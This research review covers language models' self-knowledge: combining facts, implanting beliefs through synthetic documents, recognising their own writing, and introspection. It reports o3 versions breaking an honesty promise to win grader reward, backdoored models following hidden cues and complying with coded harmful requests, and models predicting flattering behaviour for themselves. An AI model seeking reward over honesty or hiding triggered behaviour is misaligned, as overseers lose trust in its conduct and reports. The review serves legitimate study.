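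The reason was a single training target. After "the mother of Ann's", the text continues with a word such as "birthplace", so training pushes the model to predict that word at the point where it needs to work out who Ann's mother is. When the researchers removed this target, the model learned to join facts in all four runs.

Under ordinary training, the best version's two-hop accuracy peaked at 78% on average but ended well below what answer-only training achieved, between 14% and 86% depending on the run. The model could still recall both facts while its two-hop accuracy fell, so testing only the separate facts would not have revealed the decline.

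### Birth years in plain view

A model can fail to join facts even when they are all in the prompt and it has nothing to recall. For a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In one test, a model read three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had to give Bob's birth year.

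Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models were at least 99.1% accurate when the prompt stated a person's birth year directly.

Balesni found that Llama 3 8B could join facts in a prompt, which seems inconsistent with this result, but that model had been instruction-tuned and its score was above chance, not perfect. Allen-Zhu tested base models and expects that larger ones may learn the skill. Still, the result suggests that ordinary web text teaches it slowly, so a model's failure to connect two facts about itself may have nothing to do with how it stores them.

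### What frontier models can do

The best current models are much better at joining facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning), Greenblatt (2026) used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He chose combinations of facts that were unlikely to appear together in training text, and for which always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

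| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini are from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are irrelevant to the question but give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Adding them raised Gemini's two-fact score from 46%. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn Gemini's reasoning off. Greenblatt forced an immediate answer and counted a response as wrong if it included any reasoning, but he could not rule out reasoning that the service failed to report.

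OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can link more facts in an immediate answer than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (September 2026), Subramani gave both models 24 prompts, most of them chains of facts he had put together himself, and told them to answer immediately. For one prompt, the models had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his last name and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt identified Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at around four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal and had few questions, but the difference is too large to be explained by sampling chance.

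Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that looping gives it several chances to retrieve a fact, though he reports that OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence instead. The small-scale experiments found that looping helps with this problem, which makes his explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

A broader study found slower progress before Astra. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate that GPT-5.5, without writing out any reasoning, could answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. The equivalent time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

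Some language models can therefore now combine separately learned facts without written reasoning. But these tests used facts about elements, prizes and airports, which appear in many documents. They are poor evidence of whether a new model can connect its maker, name and specifications, which may have appeared only in its finetuning data. Many models also now reason in writing before they answer, which makes combining facts much easier if the model has learned them and tries to recall them.

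### Forty thousand documents about cake

The Pangolin models read hundreds of rewrites of one sentence. Synthetic document finetuning extends this idea by training a model on thousands of invented documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe the method and test how deeply it implants a belief. One of their claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

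1. The researchers write a few paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and thinks of specific examples of each.
3. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages, using the next-token objective of pretraining.

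Each invented document starts with a tag, which the model does not learn to produce. Without the tag and the web pages, the finetuned model brings up the claim when asked unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses a claim in tasks that don't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim when told it was finetuned on something false, or when another model argues against the claim for four turns. The third measure compares the model's internal representation of the claim with its representations of true statements.

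The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods. Putting a claim in the system prompt made the model use it in its work, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, which changes specific weights, did poorly throughout. The synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that affected the model's work and survived challenges. They worked much better than paraphrases of the original description. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the documents, an explanation that fits the calculation about wordings.

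Models were less consistent about claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model learned from thousands of documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it actually follows an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Whether the model appeared to believe the claim therefore depended on the task.

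The internal evidence is also mixed. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, usually classified the implanted claims as true. But a stricter probe, trained specifically to distinguish implanted claims from real knowledge, succeeded on all but the most plausible ones. The researchers acknowledge that the difference it detected might reflect some oddity of the invented documents rather than disbelief.

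### What the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to implant claims much closer to a model's own situation. They tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will earn a high score from the grader, the automatic process that marks its answers in training. They finetuned one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is seeking reward.

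In early experiments, the models reliably stated the implanted belief when asked directly, but it often did not appear in their work on other tasks. The researchers made the belief more prominent by leaving out the tag and the ordinary web pages, which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning a claim too often. Even then, recall stayed low in some test environments.

This seems to conflict with the high scores in *Believe It or Not* because the two studies counted different things. Slocum and colleagues chose tasks to which the claim was relevant, and they left out any response that did not reveal which version the model believed. A model that didn't use the claim would often produce such a response. A model writing a recipe has to give an oven temperature, but it can finish most coding tasks without considering which quotation marks the grader prefers. The high scores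 show that responses usually agreed with the implanted claim when they revealed a belief, but not how often the model used the claim.

When the belief did surface, it could change behaviour a great deal. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and gave them a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so the large change came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty.

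The documents described what the grader rewards but never how an AI model responds to it, so the models had no example to imitate. They had to work out what the information meant for their own answers, and their written reasoning often shows them doing so.

### Acting, joining and "me"

These tests place different demands on a model, and several combine more than one.

| Test | Must the model act? | Must it join separately learned facts? | Must it apply the fact to itself? |
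|---|---|---|---|
| Say what Pangolin does | No | No | No |
| Reply as Pangolin | Yes | No | No |
| Reply as Latent AI's assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Say where Russ's spouse was born | No | Yes | No |
| Write code for a smart oven | Yes | No | No |
| Choose between honesty and the grader's reward | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

The clearest evidence of a gap between stating a fact and acting on it is the difference between reciting Pangolin's description and replying as Pangolin, since both tasks start from the chatbot's name and need only one fact. The early trouble in the reward-seeking study is also evidence of this gap, although those models may have failed to think of the belief rather than to act on it. The clearest evidence of a gap between using one fact and using two comes from Russ and Hay, where the model only has to name a city. Either gap could explain the 9% for Latent AI's assistant.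 Comparing it with the 17% for Pangolin doesn't show which, because the two scores are from different models.

Only the grader experiment required a model to apply a description to its own situation. An o3 model that changes its answer because of what OpenAI's grader rewards is treating that grader as the one that will score that answer. This is better evidence of self-locating knowledge than a German reply to a prompt that names Pangolin. But the model didn't need to know its own name to do this, and may only have needed to recognise the kind of coding task that graders score.

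None of these experiments measured how much worse a model answers when a question says "you" instead of "Pangolin". Measuring that would require asking a model that really is Pangolin the same question in both forms, with no name in the system prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) comes closer. It trains a model to behave like a chatbot the model has read about, then checks whether the model gives that chatbot's name as its own.

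## Can a model tell what it is from how it behaves?

A model trained on documents saying that the chatbot Pangolin replies in German will sometimes reply in German itself when the prompt names Pangolin. In the reverse task, the model is shown some German replies and has to name the chatbot that wrote them. The documents describe Pangolin's replies but include no examples, so the model has to infer which chatbot's description fits the samples.

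### The city 16,900 kilometres from Sydney

Models can do something similar with facts about the outside world. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five cities with code names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Many places are that far from Sydney, so the model had to combine several examples to identify the city, which was Paris. The researchers added noise to the distances and left out known cities within 2,000 km, because nearby cities would have made the task too easy.

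Treutlein and colleagues trained the models on about 5,000 examples for each place, then asked them which city each name stood for. The models gave the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning and without having trained on such questions. When picking a typical local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model works out a regularity from many training examples, none of which states it.

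In another task, the models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions. They could then often write down the function, such as x + 14, though they struggled with more complicated ones. They could also find the input from the output, even though training had always given the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the functions were simple and the models already knew from pretraining how to invert them. A model that has worked out "add 14" can reverse it by subtracting 14, but it can't calculate "Latent AI" from "Pangolin" because the link between the two names is arbitrary.

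GPT-3.5 also did better after finetuning on thousands of examples than with up to 200 examples in its prompt, at least when it had to answer immediately. For "A is B" facts, the prompt works better, since models can infer "B is A" from a statement in the prompt but not from one they learned in training.

### From German replies to a name

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson tested the same kind of inference on chatbots. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. They finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with a vowel. They wrote five question-and-answer pairs about each chatbot, expanded them into 300 and checked that none contained an example of the behaviour.

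They then gave the model a conversation in which the assistant had already replied in the style of one of the chatbots. The conversation ended with a question such as "What's your name and what do you do?" Because the earlier replies were in assistant messages, the model was in effect being asked who had written them. They used 100 conversations for each number of example replies.

With no earlier replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common of the three names, less than 1% of the time. It failed to identify the other two chatbots. Replies full of words beginning with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl than no replies did. GPT-4o mini failed with all three, and copies of the models that had not read the descriptions didn't identify themselves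 as any of them.

The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Imran and colleagues note that "Albatross" and "Axolotl" take more tokens to write than "Pangolin", which could make those names harder to produce. But the models also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the other two chatbots' behaviour, which the length of a name can't explain. The models may have had trouble recognising the other two behaviours. A switch to German is obvious within a few words, whereas a wrong "no" looks like an ordinary mistake and a reply full of words that start with vowels may only look clumsy.

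The reversal curse probably doesn't explain the failures. Some of the finetuning questions asked what a chatbot does, and others asked which chatbot to use for a certain kind of reply, so the models had practised going from a description to a name. For the same reason, the success with Pangolin doesn't show that a model can overcome the curse.

### How much did the German replies add?

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin about half the time before it saw any German, so part of the 84% was there from the start. The odds of that answer rose from 0.96 (49 to 51) to at least 5.25 (84 to 16) after the German replies, which multiplied them by about 5.5. If the model had started at 5%, the same multiplication would have brought it to only 22%. A model's answers need not shift in this way, but the calculation shows how much a high score can depend on how often the model already gave that answer.

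The rise in the favourite name is also hard to interpret, because unusual replies might make a model less likely to call itself ChatGPT and more likely to give whichever new name it produces most readily. The result would be more convincing if Albatross or Axolotl had shown a similar rise.

Imran and colleagues propose two ways in which the model could get from German replies to "Pangolin":

- **Latent multi-hop reasoning.** The model first infers a description of the replies, such as "answers in German", and then recalls whose description it is.
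- **Association.** Finetuning gives the name and the description similar internal representations. German replies activate the representation of the description, which activates the name because the two are close together.

The published results could come from reasoning in steps or from association. Association seems enough to explain the Pangolin result, since the word "German" must have appeared beside the name in much of the finetuning data. The experimenters suggest questions that could distinguish the two explanations, such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian. A model that reasons in steps could answer these, while one that relies on association would have only the name it links to the replies.

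### Learning to behave like Axolotl

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues supplied the examples through training, finetuning GPT-4o in seven rounds on 50 replies each. In the first round, 30 to 40% of the words in each reply began with a vowel, and in the last round more than 90% did. The data did not mention Axolotl. A copy that had been given descriptions of the three chatbots learned the habit faster. About half its words began with a vowel after four rounds, while a copy without the descriptions took seven rounds to reach that level.

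The experimenters also asked the model its name after each round, this time with no examples in the prompt. From the third round on, it called itself Axolotl more often than Pangolin or Albatross. But its use of the name peaked after the second round, then mostly fell, and by the sixth was below its starting level, even though the model was behaving more like Axolotl. Imran and colleagues suggest that the later training may have made the model forget the descriptions.

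After the first round, the model also called itself *Pangolin* more often, even though it was learning Axolotl's habit. One would expect this if unusual training makes a model more likely to give any of its new names. The later preference for "Axolotl" may partly reflect style, since the word begins with a vowel. But "Albatross" also begins with a vowel, and the model used that name less, so style can't be the whole explanation.

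### Recognising the writing of real models

A real model's writing is also a sample of its behaviour. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a series of texts and asked them to pick the writer of each from a list of the same ten models. They were correct about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. As with Pangolin, the models gave some answers much more often than others. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of those texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves.

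Newer models are far better at a similar task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on texts by 34 models from 11 developers, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%, and the models usually mistook the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. Naming a developer is easier than identifying the exact model, so comparing the two studies exaggerates the improvement, but it is still large for a period of about a year.

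Desai and colleagues asked models who had written a text, not whether they had written it themselves. A Claude model that attributes its own story to Anthropic still has to know that it comes from Anthropic before it can conclude anything about itself. If Kimi K3 judged its own writing as other models do, it would conclude that it was Claude. Its claim about its maker would then be false, but a reasonable inference from misleading evidence.

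*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B, when asked directly whether it had written a text, claimed 85 to 88% of its own one-sentence summaries and almost none written by people. But it claimed summaries by its base model about as often as its own. It also claimed 89% of the texts it had written when a system prompt told it to write as a librarian, but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. The same network wrote both sets, so the model seems to judge whether a text sounds like its usual assistant character rather than whether it produced the text.

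Models also respond differently to their own writing when nobody asks who wrote it. In G. and Lindsey's *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), each of five chat models was more certain about the next token when reading its own replies than when reading another model's. Models could also report when someone else had written the start of their reply, but this relied on a different internal mechanism. So a model can respond differently to its own text without using that response to answer a question about who wrote it.

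### A cue that the model follows but cannot state

A developer who suspects that a hidden cue in the prompt changes a model's behaviour would like to ask the model what the cue is. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked this of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whose behaviour changed in response to such a cue. They scored each answer from 0 (no overlap with the real cue) to 1 (an exact match).

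The two models in the first comparison scored zero. Adding reversed training examples, in which the model is given the behaviour and has to produce the prompt, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses. Earlier work had reported more success with larger models and simpler cues.

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the reversal curse, since the cue always came before the behaviour in training. Ordinary finetuning adds another obstacle, because the cue is in the user's message and the model learns to write only the assistant's messages. In the model with two vectors per name, training would change the cue's input vector but not its output vector.

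A similar gap appears in *Introspection Adapters* by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026). They trained an adapter, a small add-on that makes finetuned models describe the habits they have learned, and applied it to nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, seven of the nine revealed at least once that they would comply, but none mentioned the code. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the code's name had appeared only in user messages.

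Shen and colleagues got much better results with a later stage of training. The model proposed a cue, the researchers added it to some prompts, and the model earned a reward if its behaviour changed. Final scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1 across five kinds of hidden behaviour. In four of the five, the reward rose abruptly, as though the model had suddenly found the answer.

The researchers call the result self-awareness, but trial and error can explain much of it. The models in effect ran experiments on themselves and learned from the results, as an outside investigator could. Several of the cues also came from published studies, so the models might have read about them in pretraining. The trained models could state their cues, which is useful for safety, but this is weak evidence that they knew the cues before this training.

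### Does a correct self-description need a stored fact?

Models often describe their learned behaviour correctly without a cue to report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues finetuned models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although nothing in the training had told them so. A model may be able to give this description without having stored a fact about itself based on a pattern in its choices.

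Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. They finetuned it by training an adapter on a single layer and leaving the original weights fixed. The simplest adapter has two vectors, a and b. If x is the input to the layer, the adapter changes the output by

(a · x) b

This change is always along b, and the input can affect only its size. Wang and colleagues' adapter could add as many as 64 independent directions, but it added nearly the same one whether the model was reading a question about risk or an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

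They then discarded the adapter and trained a single vector to add to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. This worked about as well as finetuning. The vector made the model both choose the risky option and describe itself as risky. In a model finetuned to be safe, the words closest to the added direction included "cautious", "lowering" and several foreign words for "reduce".

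A small hypothetical calculation shows how training on choices alone could change a self-description. Each possible answer is a pair of numbers, one for risk and one for everything else. Choosing a gamble on shares is (0.8, 0.6), choosing a gamble on a football match is (0.8, −0.6), and calling oneself "bold" is (0.6, −0.8). If each training example adds its vector to a shift d, an answer's score changes by its dot product with d.

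| Training examples | Shift d | Shares | Football | "Bold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | (0.8, 0.6) | +1.00 | +0.28 | 0 |
| Shares and football | (1.6, 0) | +1.28 | +1.28 | +0.96 |

With both examples, the parts specific to shares and football cancel out, leaving only risk. The model becomes more likely to call itself bold, though it never trained on that word and has no record of its past choices. The numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which the model already has a general representation of risk from pretraining and finetuning finds a direction that activates it.

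This would also explain why models describe their behaviour more easily than they name the chatbot that behaves that way. A model already connects words such as "risky" and "German" with the behaviour they describe, but it has to learn to connect "Axolotl" with using words that begin with a vowel.

Behaviour triggered by hidden cues also fits this account. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a cue was present. Adding a single vector, whether or not the cue was present, produced this behaviour almost perfectly, possibly because it changed how the model attended to the cue. But the model was worse than the original at reporting that it had a hidden cue. It could follow the cue without having stored any statement about it.

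*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for models trained to write insecure code or to steer a user into saying a particular word. With one vector, models described themselves correctly 76 to 87% of the time for insecure code and 53 to 66% for the word game, close to the results from a small adapter. The directions for risk and insecure code were nearly at right angles, and adding either one hardly helped a model describe the other behaviour. The experiments therefore found no sign of a general direction for self-knowledge.

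The explanation has limits. For the hidden cities, the vector worked when the researchers added it only at the city's code name, so it represented something about that name rather than a general change in the model. Five training runs on the same function produced vectors that had little in common. Finetuning all of Gemma's layers at once did not teach it to identify the cities or functions, so the single-layer results may not show what ordinary finetuning does.

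Researchers also disagree about what a single vector implies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the result on risk as a sign that these self-descriptions come partly from introspection, because the model reports a change in its own activations. But the vector might make "risky" a more likely answer to many questions, including ones about other people. The paper also describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who finetuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations. The models then reported those weights accurately. Making one concept more likely in general would not easily explain such specific numbers.

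### Five answers to "Who are you?"

If finetuning pushes a model towards a concept without giving it a settled identity, its descriptions of itself might vary from one reply to the next. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) asked models 175 questions 20 times each, in separate conversations. The questions were clear and had high stakes or obvious answers, so that ambiguity or a lack of preference would not explain disagreement between replies. Another language model then sorted the replies into groups, so that no single speaker could sincerely give replies from two different groups.

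If p is the share of replies in each group, the score for a question is

H = −Σ p log p

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. Twenty identical positions give 1, and an even split between two gives 2. The 16 ordinary chat models averaged 1.06. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had finetuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4.

When asked 20 times to say who it was and describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities. When asked how it differed from a standard assistant, it once said it could do more dangerous things, such as generate malware, which was roughly right. Another time it said it was designed to write romantic stories. Graham and colleagues warn that these are striking examples and most of its replies were vaguer.

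Another model was finetuned on harmless-looking answers that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. It often claimed to be Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but it was just as likely to name him when the user asked "Who am I?" The model seems to have become more likely to mention Hitler whoever the question was about, as one might expect if finetuning had pushed it towards the concept of Hitler. The researchers did not examine the model's internals to check this. Someone who asked only "Who are you?" might conclude that the model had adopted a new identity.

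General damage from finetuning may partly explain the contradictions. The insecure-code version solved 78% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 94% for the original. But several other finetuned models contradicted themselves without getting worse at maths.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin in 49% of conversations and something else in the others, so the average doesn't mean that it held a single belief with 49% confidence. Both that experiment and the coherence study used models finetuned on narrow data, which may be why their identities were unstable. Graham and colleagues found that two models finetuned on politically slanted answers about economics became as consistent as the original GPT-4.1 when the training also included ordinary data. Commercial models train on much broader data, so they probably describe themselves more consistently than these finetunes do, though their descriptions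 can still be wrong.

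## Is self-knowledge a stored fact or a reading of the model's own state?

A model that calls itself risk-seeking after finetuning may be repeating a stored description or reporting on its present activations. A stored description has the same weaknesses as any other stored fact, including the reversal curse. A report on present activations need not have these weaknesses, because the activations exist when the question is asked and don't depend on the order of words in a training document.

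Some facts about a model can hardly be stored in advance, such as which part of its network processed a given word. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report this. Many recent models have layers divided into subnetworks, called experts, with a router that picks a few of them for each token. A layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts, so a random guess at which one ranked highest for the word "cat" would be right one time in 256, and no document contains the answer. Geiping found that models could learn to answer such questions. Geiping classifies a model's name and provider separately, as trivia.

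Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Looking Inward*. They consider "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" unlikely to be introspective, because the finetuning data or the prompt probably includes it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may or may not be introspective, because a model that had received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication could infer this from its training, as could any other model with the same data.

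### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by asking models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on as many about Llama's, then tested both on new kinds of task. Neither model could write out any reasoning.

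Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o's. More training examples did not close the gap.

A second experiment is better evidence against stored self-descriptions. The researchers finetuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the finetuning included no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on what it learned about itself before this finetuning, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

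Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own response, arriving at "Fuji" internally and then taking the second letter. This would be two-hop reasoning with the model's own output as the middle step. It would also explain why models could not predict the length of their response or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they can't simulate a long text in one step. The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The training did not consistently help on a broader test of situational awareness, apart from one task about predicting tokens.

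Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, show how a model can appear to introspect by using public cues. They were replying to Comşa and Shanahan, who had counted a model's correct report of its sampling temperature as introspection. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. If s(b) is the score of a candidate token b, its probability at temperature T is

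p(b) = exp(s(b) / T) / Σ exp(s(w) / T)

If two candidates score 2 and 0, the first has a 98% probability at a temperature of 0.5 and a 73% probability at a temperature of 2.

Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate about themselves than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither group did better than chance. Song and colleagues compare such a report to that of a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever. By their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation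 or less.

The experiment is a good argument for that definition but weak evidence about introspection in general. Temperature is applied after the network has computed its scores for the next word, so it affects the network's internal state only through the words already chosen, which anyone can read. Song and colleagues also accept that Binder's results are evidence of privileged access in larger, finetuned models.

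A broader test with newer models found little privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their behaviour on nine evaluations. For example, the models predicted how often they would give up a correct answer in various academic subjects when a user objected. The table shows how well different answers correlated with the model's measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

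| Whose behaviour the question is about | Information supplied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| "Capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each answering about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general only made their predictions more flattering, with less harmful behaviour predicted for themselves. This doesn't contradict the results of Binder and colleagues, whose models had been trained to predict their own behaviour and only had to predict short answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

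### Injecting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided the problem of public cues by changing a model's internal state directly, a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

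A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought but also said that the ocean remained calm.

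*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector. The researchers found a group of internal features, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" by default. The vector activates many features in earlier layers that suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

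This circuit seems to come from later training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the first public checkpoint that could tell the difference came after training that contrasts better answers with worse ones. Training can also hide the ability. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts may therefore say "no" even when it could detect an injected one.

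Detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms, with naming handled in later layers. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images, reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of cases.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. They added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection and none of the ordinary trials. Even when the models could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something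 is unusual rather than detecting a change to their activations.

They also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own state as a state. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and it would often be right without monitoring itself in any richer sense. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that models can introspect. In its task, the visible text stays the same and the model must say whether and where its hidden states changed, so an odd prompt can't give away the answer.

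Even the threshold program counts as reading a state rather than recalling a stored fact, because its report would change if that state changed, whereas a memorised sentence would stay the same. Concept injection therefore shows that some self-reports depend on the model's current state, even if we decide not to call this introspection. The injections are artificial, but *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect such anomalies also help models report natural signals.

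### Retrieving a description of oneself

A model's report about itself may be accurate even if the process it describes played no part in producing the report. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility in connection with a study by Plunkett and colleagues. One of the models trained in that study, GPT-4o, learned to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented people, each with random weights for five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When asked for the weights, the model gave numbers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices.

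The model could not have guessed random weights from common sense, and it could not look back at its choices because it answered in a separate conversation. But training might have given it a stored description of its preferences as well as the preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge and Singh and colleagues stress. It could then retrieve the description without examining how it chooses. If so, its report would depend on the wording of the question as much as its recall of any other learned fact does.

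Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence that could distinguish these explanations. They repeated the training on Qwen3 32B, compared two stages of it, and found that the model learned to act on the preferences long before it could state them accurately. At the earlier stage, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. At the later stage, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report its preferences.

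The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers measured how much each component of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average similarity between the two tasks was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. The accurate models seem to have used some of the same information for both tasks, which is evidence against the idea that their self-descriptions were stored entirely separately from their preferences.

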